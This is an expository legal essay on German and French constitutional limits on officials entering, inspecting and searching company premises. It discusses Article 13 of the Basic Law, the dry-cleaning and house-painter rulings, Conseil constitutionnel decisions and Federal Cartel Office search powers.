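# German and French constitutional limits on searching corporate premises

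## What the two constitutions protect

Constitutional law in Germany and France limits when state officials may enter an office or a factory against the owner's will. Both countries extend the protection of the private home to companies, but protect companies less than households. If a company refuses entry, national law determines whether officials may enter anyway, whether a judge must agree beforehand, what the officials may do inside, and where the company can complain afterwards. The same rules apply to inspectors sent by a foreign government or an international organisation, for example to check on an AI company, because the premises are still in Germany or France.

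### Article 13 of the Basic Law

Germany's constitution, the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), makes the home inviolable in the first paragraph of Article 13. That rule alone would keep every official out, so later paragraphs contain exceptions, two of which matter for companies.

Under paragraph 2, only a judge may authorise a search, unless waiting for a judge would take too long. In that case, another authority may authorise it if a statute designates that authority for the purpose. Officials must always carry out the search in the way the statute lays down.

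Paragraph 7 covers all other intrusions. It allows officials to act to avert a danger to the public or to someone's life. If a statute authorizes it, they may also act against an acute danger to public safety and order, such as a housing shortage, an epidemic or a risk to young people. These examples have little to do with business. Read strictly, paragraph 7 would leave little room for a routine check on a factory where nobody suspects an acute danger. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) dealt with this difficulty in a 1971 ruling on a dry-cleaning business.

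Paragraph 7 of Article 13 was paragraph 3 until 1998, when parliament inserted four new paragraphs before it on bugging and other technical surveillance of homes. Older rulings use the old number. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *1 BvR 1113/85* (1987), for example, concerns a court-appointed expert who was to enter the home of someone outside the lawsuit, and its list of provisions cites the present paragraph 7 as "Article 13(3)".

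Article 19 requires a statute that restricts any basic right to name the right and its article, which is why German statutes on inspections often contain a clause naming Article 13. Article 19 also allows anyone whose rights a public authority violates to go to court.

### How a word for "home" came to cover offices

Article 13 of the German constitution protects the *Wohnung*, which in everyday speech means a flat. The Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) explained in *1 BvR 2138/05* (2007) that the article protects privacy in its spatial form. As a rule, the state and anyone it empowers may not intrude on that space against the occupants' will. To make this protection work in practice, the court reads *Wohnung* widely to include workrooms, plants and business premises.

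The case concerned a Bavarian house painter who worked under a permit for travelling trades. The regional chamber of crafts, a public body that keeps the register of craft businesses, suspected that he was running an ordinary workshop and wanted to see it. He said he had no workshop, only a garage where he kept his tools and which he also used privately. The chamber argued that people who open their business rooms to the outside world have little need of protection there. The court held that Article 13 covered the rooms anyway and found for the painter. A rule that protected homes but not workplaces would have had to separate the garage's private use from its business use.

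The chamber's argument still has some force. German courts give it weight once they have accepted that some protection exists and are deciding how strong it is.

Although a company has no private life in the usual sense, Article 19(3) of the Basic Law extends basic rights to domestic legal persons as far as the nature of the right allows. In *1 BvR 1202/84* (1987), the Bundesverfassungsgericht applied Article 13 to the premises of a limited company. A bailiff had searched them for several creditors at once, only some of whom had obtained a judge's order, and the court ruled that such a search breaches Article 13(1). Because Article 19(3) refers to domestic legal persons, a subsidiary with its seat in Germany can rely on Article 13 even if an American firm owns it, but on the wording alone the American parent cannot.

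Lower courts ordinarily apply these rules. A judge at a local court (*Amtsgericht*) typically signs the search order in a criminal case, and administrative courts hear most disputes about inspections. A person or company that has failed in the other courts can complain to the Constitutional Court that a public authority, including another court, has violated a basic right, and the Constitutional Court can quash the decision.

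### The European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies, binds both Germany and France. Its rights to respect for private life, home and correspondence (Article 8) and to a fair trial (Article 6) also protect companies.

European courts initially disagreed over whether Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects business premises. In 1989 the Court of Justice of the European Communities, ruling on a competition investigation at the chemicals firm Hoechst, held that it does not, reasoning that the article concerns the personal freedom of human beings. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 covers a lawyer's office, citing the wide German reading of *Wohnung* and the broad French word *domicile*. It added that states might interfere more freely with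 business premises than with homes. In *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), the same court held that the right can in certain circumstances include respect for a company's registered office, branches and other business premises.

### France: protection without an article on the home

The French constitution of 1958 has no counterpart to Article 13. Its preamble refers to the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789, which has the force of constitutional law and which the Assemblée nationale's *Constitution* prints after the modern articles. The protection of premises comes from two articles of the Declaration and, historically, from one article of the 1958 text. The Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews statutes against the constitution, has developed this protection case by case.

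Article 2 of the Declaration lists liberty among the natural rights of man. The Conseil constitutionnel's standard formula is that this liberty implies respect for private life and, in particular, the inviolability of the home. The formula appears, for instance, in *Décision n° 2015-464 QPC* (2015), on people who obstruct planning inspectors.

Article 16 declares that a society without a guarantee of rights and a separation of powers has no constitution. The Conseil constitutionnel infers from this that a statute may not substantially impair a person's right to an effective remedy before a court. Its *Décision n° 2026-1190 QPC* (2026) applies that rule to companies. The electrical-equipment maker Legrand and others complained about searches in criminal investigations. A company that was searched without becoming a suspect had no way to contest the search, although the documents could later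 be used as evidence against it before the competition authority. The Council agreed that the law had violated Article 16 until 24 March 2019. Since 25 March 2019, a person who has undergone a search but has not been prosecuted can ask a judge to annul it. The Council also ruled that nobody could use its finding to challenge searches from before that date, so the decision had little practical value for anyone searched in those years.

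Article 66 of the 1958 Constitution forbids arbitrary detention and makes the judiciary the guardian of individual liberty. It was once the main basis for protecting the home. In 1983 the Council struck down a provision that let tax officials investigate in private places, because Article 66 made judges responsible for protecting the inviolability of the home and the provision did not give them enough of a role. In 1999 the Council narrowed Article 66 to cases in which somebody loses their freedom, such as police custody or compulsory hospital treatment, and protection of the home came under Article 2 instead.

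According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-1044 QPC* (2023), the change of article means that the constitution no longer requires a judge's authorisation for officials to enter even a home, unless they are investigating crime. The Conseil still treats a judge's authorisation or supervision as an essential safeguard, and it closely scrutinises statutes that omit it. In 2019 it struck down a power that let municipal housing officials enter flats without the occupant's consent or a judge's approval. In 2013 it accepted that customs officers could board ships without a judge's prior authorisation, since a ship can sail away, but it still struck down the statute because it allowed visits at any hour and gave people on board no adequate way to challenge them afterwards. It requires even fewer safeguards for administrative checks on premises that are not homes.

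A German law allowing officials to search companies without a judge's authorization would conflict with the text of Article 13(2). The French parliament would have to persuade the Constitutional Council that such a law contained adequate other safeguards, which is easier for companies under administrative control, at least under the French constitution alone.

The Council does not rule on individual searches. A statute already in force can reach it when a party to an ordinary case raises a priority constitutional question (QPC). The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, or the Cour de cassation, the highest civil and criminal court, then decides whether to refer the question. It does so if the provision applies to the case, the Council has not already upheld it (unless circumstances have changed), and the question is new or serious.

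A company is more likely to deal with judges in lower courts. The liberties judge (*juge des libertés et de la détention*) authorises searches by many administrative authorities. The first president, who heads a court of appeal, hears appeals against those orders and complaints about how officials carried out the search. In the most serious or complex criminal cases, an investigating judge (*juge d'instruction*) leads the inquiry and can order searches.

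### Entry, inspection, search and seizure

At a software company with a floor of desks and a server room, for example, the legal requirements depend on what officials do after they enter.

An *entry right* is a statutory power to go into premises and look around without searching for anything hidden. For example, it lets an official walk through an office and note that the server room exists and is running.

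*Inspection* means examining what is on view or what the company provides on request. For example, an official asks an engineer to open a server's access log and checks it against the rules the company must follow.

*Search* means purposefully looking for people, objects or information that the occupant has not disclosed. For example, officials might go through laptops and mail folders themselves to find a message that nobody has handed over.

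*Seizure* means taking control of a thing or of data as evidence. Officials carry off a laptop under seal.

The distinction between inspection and search causes the most trouble. In the painter's case, the chamber of crafts argued that its visit could not be a search because the trader had to produce his papers, so its staff would not need to look for them. The Constitutional Court also considered the visit's purpose, which means a visit can be a search even if the official touches nothing. If the chamber already has evidence that someone is working unregistered, a visit probably serves at least partly to investigate an offence, and Article 13(2) then requires a judge's order.

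French law puts more weight on coercion. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2016-536 QPC* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of visit by administrative authorities. Officials without a judge's order need the occupant's consent and have limited powers, while those with an order can enter without consent and seize things. The Conseil had already drawn this distinction in 1988, when it upheld stock-exchange investigators' power to enter business premises and obtain documents. The investigators could not use force, search the premises or seize anything, and a company that turned them away risked only a penalty.

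The Council regards handing over documents under the environmental code as voluntary because officials cannot take them by force, but this is open to argument, since refusal can bring six months in prison and a fine of 15,000 euros. The companies in *Colas Est* challenged this kind of reasoning. In November 1985, French competition inspectors entered 56 companies on the same day without a judge's order and left with several thousand documents. The French courts held that no search had taken place. The companies replied that inspectors who can switch from inspecting to searching at any moment are always inspecting under the threat of a search, and that the inspectors' reports did not even record which power they had used. The European Court of Human Rights did not decide whether the operations were searches, but found that they had intruded on the companies' "homes" either way.

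For a software company, the distinction between looking at data and taking it matters at least as much. When the Conseil constitutionnel reviewed the emergency powers that followed the Paris attacks of November 2015, it treated reading data on a computer at the premises as part of the search and upheld it. It examined the power to copy the data separately and struck it down. French criminal procedure also treats copying as seizure, since an investigating judge can seize data either by taking the device or by making a copy in front of the people who attend the search. Officials can therefore carry out a seizure even if the company keeps its servers and continues working.

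## Germany: entering a business to inspect it without a judge

German officials routinely enter restaurants, workshops and factories to inspect them, usually without asking a judge. The wording of Article 13(7) allows this only where there is a danger. The Constitutional Court (BVerfG) reconciled the practice with the text on 13 October 1971, in a case about a dry-cleaning business. The ruling, cited as BVerfGE 32, 54 after its volume and page in the official reports, is still the leading case. *Jurisprudencia del Tribunal Constitucional Federal Alemán* (Schwabe, 2009), a Spanish-language selection of the court's most important rulings, places it first in the chapter on the home.

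### The dry-cleaning case

In Germany, anyone running certain crafts as an independent business with fixed premises must be entered in the register of crafts (*Handwerksrolle*), which normally requires a master craftsman's certificate. The chambers of crafts have to determine who belongs on the register. This can be hard to do from outside the premises, because the duty to register depends partly on whether a business works in the manner of a craft.

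Section 17 of the Crafts Code (*Handwerksordnung*), a statute first enacted in 1953, requires businesses that are on the register, or ought to be, to give the chamber information. It also allows the chamber's agents to enter their land and business premises to check. The section is still in the justice ministry's text of the code as of January 2024, *Gesetz zur Ordnung des Handwerks (Handwerksordnung)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2024). The 1971 case concerned whether this power was compatible with Article 13 when the owner of a dry-cleaning business did not want the visit.

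The wording of the constitution favoured the owner. Paragraph 7 permits "interferences and restrictions" only to avert a danger. A gap in the register of crafts threatens nobody's life and is hard to see as an acute danger to public safety. If a dry cleaner's shop counted as a *Wohnung*, the chamber seemed to have no right to enter without the owner's consent.

The court rejected one defence of the power, that a shop is not a *Wohnung* and Article 13 therefore does not apply. It based its ruling on a version of the other defence, that Article 13 applies but a short visit during opening hours is too slight to count as an "interference".

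### How the court dealt with paragraph 7

The court began with the scope of the right. Earlier German constitutions had also protected the home, and under the Weimar constitution of 1919 the dominant view among lawyers was that this protection covered business premises. The court saw no sign that the framers of the Basic Law had wanted to abandon that view. It also pointed to the importance the Basic Law attaches to work, reasoning that people develop their personality partly through their occupation, so it makes sense to protect the rooms where they pursue it.

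Many statutes on trade, workplaces and taxes already gave officials a right to enter businesses, and some of these rights were much older than the Basic Law. Few depended on an acute danger. If paragraph 7 applied to every such visit, most of these rights would be unconstitutional, and ordinary supervision of the economy would largely stop. The court did not believe that the drafters of the Basic Law had intended this. The examples in the paragraph, such as a housing shortage, suggest that they were thinking of people's flats.

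The court then explained why a business could be treated differently from a flat, where people withdraw from others, even though the same article protects both. A business exists to deal with others, and by using the rooms for that purpose, its owner has to some extent taken them out of the private sphere. What happens there also affects other people, such as customers, employees and neighbours, so the authorities responsible for protecting them should be able to inspect the premises, within limits.

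From this the court concluded that the customary entry rights are not "interferences and restrictions" in the sense of paragraph 7, so they do not need an acute danger. Article 13(1) still applies to them, however, and so does the principle of proportionality, under which the state may burden people only as far as a legitimate aim requires. The court turned these into four conditions, which the BVerfG (2007) restated in the house painter's case:

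- A specific statutory provision must authorise officials to enter the rooms.
- The entry and the inspection must serve a permitted purpose and be necessary for it.
- The statute must make clear why officials may enter, what they may inspect and how far the inspection may go.
- Officials may come only at times when the rooms are normally available for business use.

The court upheld the chamber's power. It also insisted that the power to enter and look around is separate from a power to search, for which paragraph 2 requires a judge.

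### The conditions in practice

A chamber of crafts that wants to inspect a joiner's workshop can rely on section 17, which specifically covers entering premises, but not on its general statutory task of promoting the interests of the crafts. Some courts and commentators had derived a broad duty to police the crafts from that task, but the BVerfG pointed out that the provision does not mention entering rooms. An authority therefore needs a specific power of entry or the owner's consent, however broad its mandate.

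The court's reasoning fits a closed research laboratory less well. The argument that the owner has opened the rooms to the world is weak here, because no customers come in and the company may have spent heavily to keep strangers out. The other half of the court's argument still applies, because a laboratory that stores solvents or pathogens can harm its staff and neighbours even if it is closed to the public. The 1971 conditions therefore probably apply to it as they do to a workshop, but the purpose and scope of the inspection matter more. If a statute lets officials check how a laboratory stores solvents, they may look at the cabinets and the ventilation but may not read the research notebooks on the next bench.

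The visit must also be necessary, which it is not if the official's file already answers the question. If a document would settle the matter just as well, the company can argue that the authority should have requested it instead, though the authority can often reply that it needs to check whether the document is accurate.

A statute that allows entry to "business premises" should not be read as covering a home office. An engineer who works at the kitchen table has not turned the kitchen into business premises in any ordinary sense, and the reasons for the weaker protection do not apply, because the room is not there to receive the public and the rest of the family lives in it. Officials can enter against the occupants' will only if the danger required by paragraph 7 exists or, if they intend to search, with a judge's order.

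Whether inspectors can enter at night depends on how the particular business uses its rooms. They can enter a bakery at three in the morning if the bakers are at work, but not an accountant's office. The answer is less clear for a server hall that runs all night with nobody in it. The machines are in use, but the court's formula refers to the times when the *rooms* are normally available for business use, and a company could argue that this means the hours when its staff are there.

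### The house painter's case

For decades the four conditions did little to restrict the chambers of crafts. Until the house painter's case, courts and commentators read section 17 broadly, allowing the chamber to visit any business unless it was clear from the outset that no craft was involved. A Bavarian court had adopted this reading as early as 1956, and by 2007 only one of the published rulings the Constitutional Court listed had rejected it.

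The painter had qualified as a journeyman but had never taken the master's examination or applied for any exemption. He therefore could not go on the register, and the chamber knew this. In October 2003 its agent visited his business and found nobody in. When the agent announced a second visit, the painter replied that the chamber had no right of entry and banned its agents from his property. The chamber then asked the responsible authority to start proceedings against him for a regulatory offence.

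The painter went to the administrative court in March 2004 and later asked it to declare that the chamber could not inspect his home or business. He lost, and the Bavarian higher administrative court refused to let him appeal. Both courts thought section 17 was meant for businesses whose status was uncertain.

The German Confederation of Skilled Crafts, the chambers' national umbrella body, defended the practice before the Constitutional Court. It put the number of formal inspections under section 17 at fewer than 60 a year nationwide, or slightly more than one per chamber. It argued that a visit is much milder than a search, that everyone in the trade has to expect one, and that a business can refuse to answer questions in certain cases. It added that the duty to give information exists to find out who qualifies, so it would be pointless if it applied only to people who were certain to qualify.

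The local chamber also argued that a short look at the painter's premises was the least intrusive option and the only sensible one. Otherwise, it said, it would have to watch him, question his customers or place sham orders with him.

This point about methods applies only if the chamber was entitled to investigate the painter, and the court held that it was not. The point is otherwise fair, since many people would rather show an inspector round for twenty minutes than have somebody question their customers.

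Section 17 satisfied the conditions that the BVerfG considered first. It was a specific provision, it stated a purpose, which was to check whether a business met the requirements for registration, and it named the places that the chamber could inspect. It referred to section 29 of the Trade Code (*Gewerbeordnung*), the general statute on running a business, for the scope of the inspection and the permitted hours.

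Since the painter could not be registered, an inspection could not serve its purpose of helping the chamber keep the register correct. The court concluded more generally that the chamber has no right to enter if any requirement for registration is recognisably missing. The same applies to a business that plainly has no fixed premises or plainly does not work as a craft.

The court considered several other purposes and rejected them all:

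- **Catching unregistered traders.** Chambers of crafts represent their members. They are not prosecutors. Since 2004 section 17 has also forbidden them to use what they learn for any purpose other than checking registration, and parliament's explanatory notes left the pursuit of illicit work to the police, prosecutors and public-order authorities.
- **Getting a business closed down.** The chamber had once been able to apply for this itself, but parliament had repealed that provision. The authority now in charge can gather its own evidence and pass it to the chamber.
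- **Protecting competitors.** The court thought it needed no explanation why an entry right cannot serve this purpose.

The chamber may inspect a business to decide whether someone belongs on the register, but not to find out whether someone has broken the law. Suspected offences are a matter for other authorities, which have to follow stricter rules and may need a judge's approval. A painter who might qualify for the register therefore has to let the chamber in, while one who certainly does not qualify can keep it out.

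The court did not strike down section 17, because it could be read narrowly enough to comply with Article 13. It quashed the two lower decisions as far as they concerned the inspection and sent the case back. It also said, unusually, that the lower courts' approach was a sign of a general neglect of basic rights. One of them had relied on a provision no longer in force, and the other had not corrected the mistake.

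Three judges decided the case, rather than one of the court's two senates of eight. A panel of three can uphold a complaint only if the court has already settled the constitutional question, so it had no power to replace the 1971 doctrine. It could still insist on a strict reading, and it warned that a loose one would hollow out the protection of Article 13(1). The warning covered entry rights in general as well as section 17.

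A company that turns German inspectors away risks a court later disagreeing with it about the four conditions. The painter kept the inspectors out, but he faced possible proceedings for an offence, and his lawsuit was back at the first court in March 2007, three years after he had filed it. The authorities can enforce the right of entry under section 17 by compulsion, so it is stronger than the power of the French stock-exchange investigators in 1988, who could only leave and seek a penalty.

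### Entry rights in today's statutes

German lawmakers now use the 1971 model as a pattern for drafting entry rights, including outside the crafts, where most inspections take place. Section 29 of the Trade Code follows it closely and covers trades that need a licence, such as pawnbrokers and private security firms. Officials may enter their land and business premises during normal business hours, inspect them and look at business records. To prevent an acute danger, they may also enter during the day outside those hours, or enter premises that are also used as living quarters.

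The subsection on entry ends with a clause naming Article 13, as Article 19 requires when a law restricts that right. But the clause covers only visits outside business hours and visits to living quarters. Parliament evidently thought that an ordinary visit during business hours does not restrict the right at all, as the court had held in 1971.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act (*Arbeitsschutzgesetz*) works in much the same way. Labour inspectors may enter and examine workplaces during operating and working hours. Outside those hours, they may do so only if the employer consents or there is an acute danger. If the workplace is in a home, the residents must consent unless there is an acute danger, so the employer's consent alone does not allow inspectors to enter an employee's flat.

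The VAT Act (*Umsatzsteuergesetz*) contains a more intrusive example. During business and working hours, tax officials may enter the premises of anyone who runs a business or practises a profession, without notice, to establish facts that could matter for the tax. They may not enter living quarters against the occupant's will unless there is an acute danger. If their findings give them reason to, they can go straight to a full tax audit without the usual prior order, provided they tell the business in writing.

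This purpose is much broader than the one in section 17 of the Crafts Code. "Facts that could matter for the tax" covers a large part of what any company does, and the findings can lead directly to a more thorough examination. How well companies are protected by the condition that a statute must state its purpose clearly therefore depends on how narrowly parliament defines that purpose. The painter won because the stated purpose was narrow, but a company facing a broad one has to rely more on the other conditions and on the distinction between inspection and search.

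Under these statutes, the level of protection depends on how a room is used. Rooms used only as living space have the full protection of paragraph 7. Rooms used for both living and business have nearly as much under the Trade Code, because officials may enter them only by day and only if there is an acute danger. Rooms used only for business are protected by the four conditions while in use, and more strongly when closed.

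Mixed premises cause the most disputes, because owner and inspector can describe the same room differently. The painter said that he also used his garage privately, and the crafts confederation claimed that section 17 covered such rooms anyway. The Constitutional Court did not have to decide the point, because the visit had no permitted purpose regardless of how the garage was used. A start-up in its founder's house can often argue that a room is also private, while a company with offices in a separate building rarely can.

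### The objection that the court took back what it gave

Legal scholars have criticised the 1971 ruling for recognising a right and then exempting most intrusions from the constitutional text that limits them. An official who enters a workshop against the owner's wishes interferes with the owner's control of the room, in any normal sense of the word. Yet the court gives "interference" one meaning for a flat and another for a workshop, a difference that nothing in the wording supports.

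The 1971 doctrine also has a logical problem. Lawyers normally ask first whether the state has interfered with a right, and only then whether the interference was justified. Under the doctrine, a visit that meets the four conditions is not an interference in the sense of paragraph 7. Yet the conditions concern purpose, necessity and clear statutory limits, which a court normally examines to decide whether an interference is justified. The problem appears in the house painter's case, where the BVerfG started from the position that such entry rights are not interferences under paragraph 7, found that one condition was missing, and concluded that the courts below had allowed an unjustified interference with Article 13(1).

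The limits on inspections come from a court ruling rather than the text of the Basic Law, so a later court could relax them without a constitutional amendment.

The simplest alternative would be to take business premises out of Article 13 and protect them through other basic rights, such as the freedom to pursue an occupation. The European Court of Justice took a similar approach to the European Convention in *Hoechst*. The words of Article 13 would then mean the same thing everywhere. But companies would be worse off overall, because they would lose the rule that a judge must authorise a search, which is the most valuable part of the article for them. Germany would also still have to respect business premises under the Convention after *Niemietz*.

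Another proposal separates rooms that are open to the public from rooms that are not. A shop floor would have little or no protection during opening hours, while a storeroom or laboratory would have the full protection of paragraph 7. This follows the court's argument about openness further than the court did. But inspectors mostly need to see the rooms that are closed to the public. A food inspector could enter the dining room freely but could enter the kitchen, where the food is prepared, only if there were an acute danger.

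Another approach is to accept that inspections are interferences but read paragraph 7 more broadly, as the crafts confederation did in 2007. It argued that breaches of the law are themselves an acute danger, because without inspections the state would leave compliance to chance and each citizen's whim. But paragraph 7 also applies to flats. If a missing entry in the register of crafts were an acute danger, officials could use the same argument to enter somebody's living room. The court did not accept that paragraph 7 could justify the chamber's visits.

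Parliament could have settled the matter in 1998, when it rewrote much of Article 13, by giving business premises their own paragraph. Instead, it only moved the old paragraph 3 to its present place. This is weak evidence that parliament approved of the 1971 solution, because the reform was about bugging homes and few members were probably thinking about trade inspectors.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the text. But the court's solution keeps paragraph 7 strict for homes while letting ordinary inspections continue, a practical advantage that is hard to match. Whether it protects companies enough depends on how seriously judges take the four conditions, and before 2007 many did not take the requirement of a permitted purpose very seriously.

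## Germany: when a judge must order the search

Even where officials may walk through a workshop without a judge's order, they need one to search its drawers. Companies have the same right to a judge's order for a search as people have in their homes. A company that wants to resist officials therefore needs to know when a visit becomes a search and whether companies of its kind can invoke Article 13.

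### Where an inspection becomes a search

German courts take their definition of a search from a Constitutional Court ruling of 3 April 1979, BVerfGE 51, 97, on bailiffs who enter debtors' homes to find things to seize. Officials conduct a search when they try to track down something, even just a fact, that the occupant will not voluntarily hand over or disclose. The court added in 1987 that this is a search only if the occupant wants to keep the matter secret.

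It did so in the case of the court-appointed expert, who had to measure how much noise passed between the two halves of a semi-detached house. The buyers of one half wanted to undo their purchase because of poor soundproofing. The couple next door, who were not parties to the lawsuit, would not say whether they would let the expert in. On the morning of 3 September 1984 a bailiff arrived with the expert, a police officer and a locksmith, and the expert took his measurements.

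The premier of Hesse argued before the Constitutional Court that an expert's visit to measure how well a couple's wall kept out sound was a search, because measuring goes further than noticing what a home looks like. The court disagreed, because the couple did not want to hide this information and nobody had rummaged through their belongings. The couple still won, because the local court had ordered the visit without hearing them first, although the matter was not urgent. At a hearing, they could have suggested a less stressful arrangement, such as letting their daughter receive the expert.

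Using an instrument does not by itself turn an inspection into a search. An official who measures how much electricity a server hall draws is probably only inspecting if the company does not keep the figure secret. The case for requiring a judge's order is much stronger if the company guards the figure because competitors could use it to work out how much computing the company does, since the official is then looking for a concealed fact.

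Until recently, German courts disagreed about whether officials who merely open a door can be searching. In *Wohnungsbetretung zwecks Überstellung im Dublin III-Verfahren* (2023), a case about police who entered an asylum seeker's room to transfer him to another country, the Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) held that officials search only if they go in and then do something in the rooms. On that view, police who see the person they want as soon as the door opens have entered but not searched.

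The Constitutional Court rejected this on 30 September 2025, in a case about a deportation from a refugee shelter. The civil-rights organisation GFF (2026) explains in a note for practitioners that police need a judge's order to enter a room to find someone, regardless of what they encounter inside. Otherwise the protection would depend on chance, such as whether the room is small enough to see all at once.

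By the same reasoning, an official who enters an open-plan office to find a particular laptop is searching, even if the laptop is on the first desk. The 2025 case concerned a room where somebody lived, and a court might be less strict about a workplace, which officials can often enter for other reasons. But the court had already considered the purpose of the visit in the house painter's case, which concerned a business.

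An inspection can become a search during a single visit. Suppose a labour inspector comes to a data centre to check the cooling and emergency exits of a server room. She is inspecting when she walks through the room with an engineer and looks at the ventilation. If she asks him to open a cupboard that should contain fire extinguishers and he does, she is still inspecting, because the company is showing her what she asked to see and the cupboard concerns safety.

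During an inspection, a company's engineer refuses to open a locked cupboard. The inspector suspects that it holds machines the company has not declared, so she takes the key from its hook and opens it. This is a search because she is looking for something particular that the company has declined to show her. Reading through the folders on a console would also be a search. She should have noted the refusal and left. Her authority could then apply to a judge for a search order, but only if a statute gives it a power to search, which a right to inspect does not include.

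A company has weaker protection than a household against inspections, but not against searches. The BVerfG treats business premises like homes when it explains why a judge must check a search beforehand. In 1971, the argument that a business opens itself to the public weakened the dry cleaner's position. That argument has little force for searches, because a shop invites customers to the counter but keeps them away from the filing cabinets.

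### The application and the order

A company search usually starts with a public prosecutor, who applies to the local court. The suspect is often an employee, because German criminal law punishes people, and a company can only be fined for a regulatory offence. *Durchsuchung III* (Burhoff, 2026), a law blog by a former appeal judge, describes an investigation into a department head at a company's logistics centre, whom prosecutors suspect of supplying kiosks and petrol stations with an illegal tobacco product. The case depends partly on whether customers chew the product, which is legal, or suck it, which is not.

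The Code of Criminal Procedure (*Strafprozessordnung*) distinguishes between searching a suspect's rooms and searching somebody else's. Section 102 lets a judge order a search of a suspect's rooms on the presumption that it will turn up evidence. Section 103 covers everyone else and requires facts from which the judge can conclude that the evidence is there. *Durchsuchung I* (Burhoff 2026) outlines a Constitutional Court decision of 3 August 2026, according to which section 102 applies to every room a suspect actually uses, including workrooms shared with people who are not suspects. A company's office can therefore be searched under the looser test if a suspected manager shares it with colleagues who are not suspects. The court applies special requirements to searches of people who are not suspects and have given officials no cause to search them.

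The judge must also ask whether the search is proportionate. The BVerfG requires an allegation that the authorities can describe concretely, an intrusion reasonably proportionate to the strength of the suspicion, and a prospect of finding suitable evidence. The European Court of Human Rights also considers how serious the offence is and how the order came about, according to the criminal-law journal HRRS's report on *Buck v. Germany* (application no. 41604/98). In that case, officials searched a businessman's firm and home over a speeding offence that they attributed to his son, and the Court ruled against Germany.

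Since BVerfGE 42, 212, a ruling of 1976, the judge's order has had to describe the suspected offence, briefly but as precisely as the circumstances allow, and the evidence that the officials are to look for. Stock phrases are not enough because, as the BVerfG explained in a later case, the description marks the outer limits of the search, so that the company and a higher court can check what the officials did against it.

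In November 2007 the local court in Langenfeld, near Düsseldorf, issued an order that failed this test. It ordered a search of business premises for papers showing that somebody practised a craft or trade. The list included contracts of every kind, invoices, bank records, accounts, card indexes, diaries, correspondence, receipts and savings books, followed by "etc." The BVerfG held that this covered nearly every business paper imaginable. A prosecutor's request to a software company for "all emails and files" is open to the same objection.

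The other order, from Wuppertal in July 2013, named a limited company that did not exist at the address, although several firms with similar names did. The BVerfG ruled that the order was too vague and that every firm it might have referred to could complain. The ruling matters for corporate groups, whose subsidiaries often have nearly identical names and share a building.

### Carrying out the search, and complaining about it

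On 27 May 1997 the Constitutional Court held in BVerfGE 96, 44 that a search order no longer justifies a search after six months at the latest, because the judge assessed the suspicion as it stood on the day of the order. Prosecutors may not stockpile orders for later use. HVBG's *Zwangsvollstreckung, Durchsuchungsanordnung* (1998), a digest from the federation of accident insurers, records that officials in that case breached Article 13 by searching after the order had expired.

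The order also limits how long officials may stay. In the 1987 case of the bailiff acting for several creditors, the Constitutional Court held that Article 13 covers the length of a visit as well as the entry. According to HVBG's *Verfassungsrechtlich zulässiger Umfang von Durchsuchung durch Gerichtsvollzieher* (1987), the bailiff could lawfully act for creditors who had no order only if this did not prolong his stay.

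Officials searching a modern office can rarely read everything on the spot. Section 110 of the Code of Criminal Procedure allows them to secure papers and data provisionally and review them elsewhere before deciding what to seize. A company can thus lose control of a large amount of data unrelated to the case. The BVerfG addressed this in 2005, on a complaint by three men and a limited company against orders from Hamburg courts. It allowed officials to take data carriers but told them to avoid, as far as possible, acquiring confidential data irrelevant to the case. If officials break the rules seriously, deliberately or arbitrarily, a court may have to exclude the evidence.

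Prosecutors and police can search without a judge's order if there is "danger in delay" (*Gefahr im Verzug*), meaning that the evidence would probably disappear before a judge could decide. For years they used this exception generously. The BVerfG (2001) narrowed it in BVerfGE 103, 142. A judge must normally order the search, and officials who act without an order must point to facts of the particular case. Speculation, hypothetical considerations and general police experience are not enough, and the courts review the officials' decision in full.

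Officials may search without a judge's order only if specific facts show that waiting would endanger the evidence. Staff can delete computer files in seconds, so if the general possibility of deletion were enough, officials would never need a judge to search a company that keeps its records on computers. A prosecutor can rely on having seen an employee wiping a disk, but not on the assumption that software engineers know how to do so. Officials must also record why they could not wait, and the BVerfG requires the justice administration to organise its courts so that a judge is available.

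After the search, the company can lodge a complaint with the regional court, and if that fails it has a month to go to the Constitutional Court. Such complaints were once nearly pointless, because the search was over by the time a court considered them and courts dismissed them as moot. The Constitutional Court ended this practice in BVerfGE 96, 27 (BVerfG 1997). One complainant's home and business had been searched for an all-band radio receiver under an order a local court issued in December 1989. The Constitutional Court held that people must be able to have a serious intrusion reviewed if it typically ends before any court can deal with it. It has since confirmed that this applies to searches of business premises. The company may win only a declaration that the search was unlawful, but a record of unlawful searches makes judges more careful in later cases.

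### A regulator with both powers: the Federal Cartel Office

Regulators can also search companies if a statute gives them the power. Under section 59a of the Competition Act (*Gesetz gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen*), the Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority, may enter a company during normal business hours and examine the business records that the company has to present. It can do this without a judge's order. Under section 59b, it needs a judge's order to search business premises, homes, land and objects, and it must have reason to presume that they contain documents it is entitled to see. In practice, the local court in Bonn, where the office is based, issues the order.

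During a search, the office's staff may examine books and records in whatever form the company stores them, and may access all information that the company itself can access. An order to search a company's premises can therefore cover data stored elsewhere. Staff may also seal rooms and files for as long as the search requires. They can require employees to provide information that could give access to evidence, including passwords, and to explain facts and documents connected with the search.

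The statute contains a narrower version of the constitutional exception. If waiting would endanger the search, officials may start without a judge's order, but only during business hours, and their written record must state the facts that made them think they could not wait. The company can challenge an order under the complaint rules of the Code of Criminal Procedure. If the office wants to impose a fine for a cartel, that code largely governs the search as well.

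Section 59b is the closest thing in German law to a template for regulatory searches of technology companies. It shows that parliament can give a civilian authority far-reaching access to electronic records without breaching Article 13, as long as a judge reviews each case first.

### How closely judges look

These rules protect a company only if the judge reads the application critically, and there is little evidence on whether judges do. In *Ein Stückchen mehr Rechtsstaat*, published in a civil rights yearbook, Müller-Heidelberg (1998) asserted that specialists agreed the requirement of a judicial order offered no protection in practice. This is one critic's opinion, and it predates the 2001 ruling on danger in delay.

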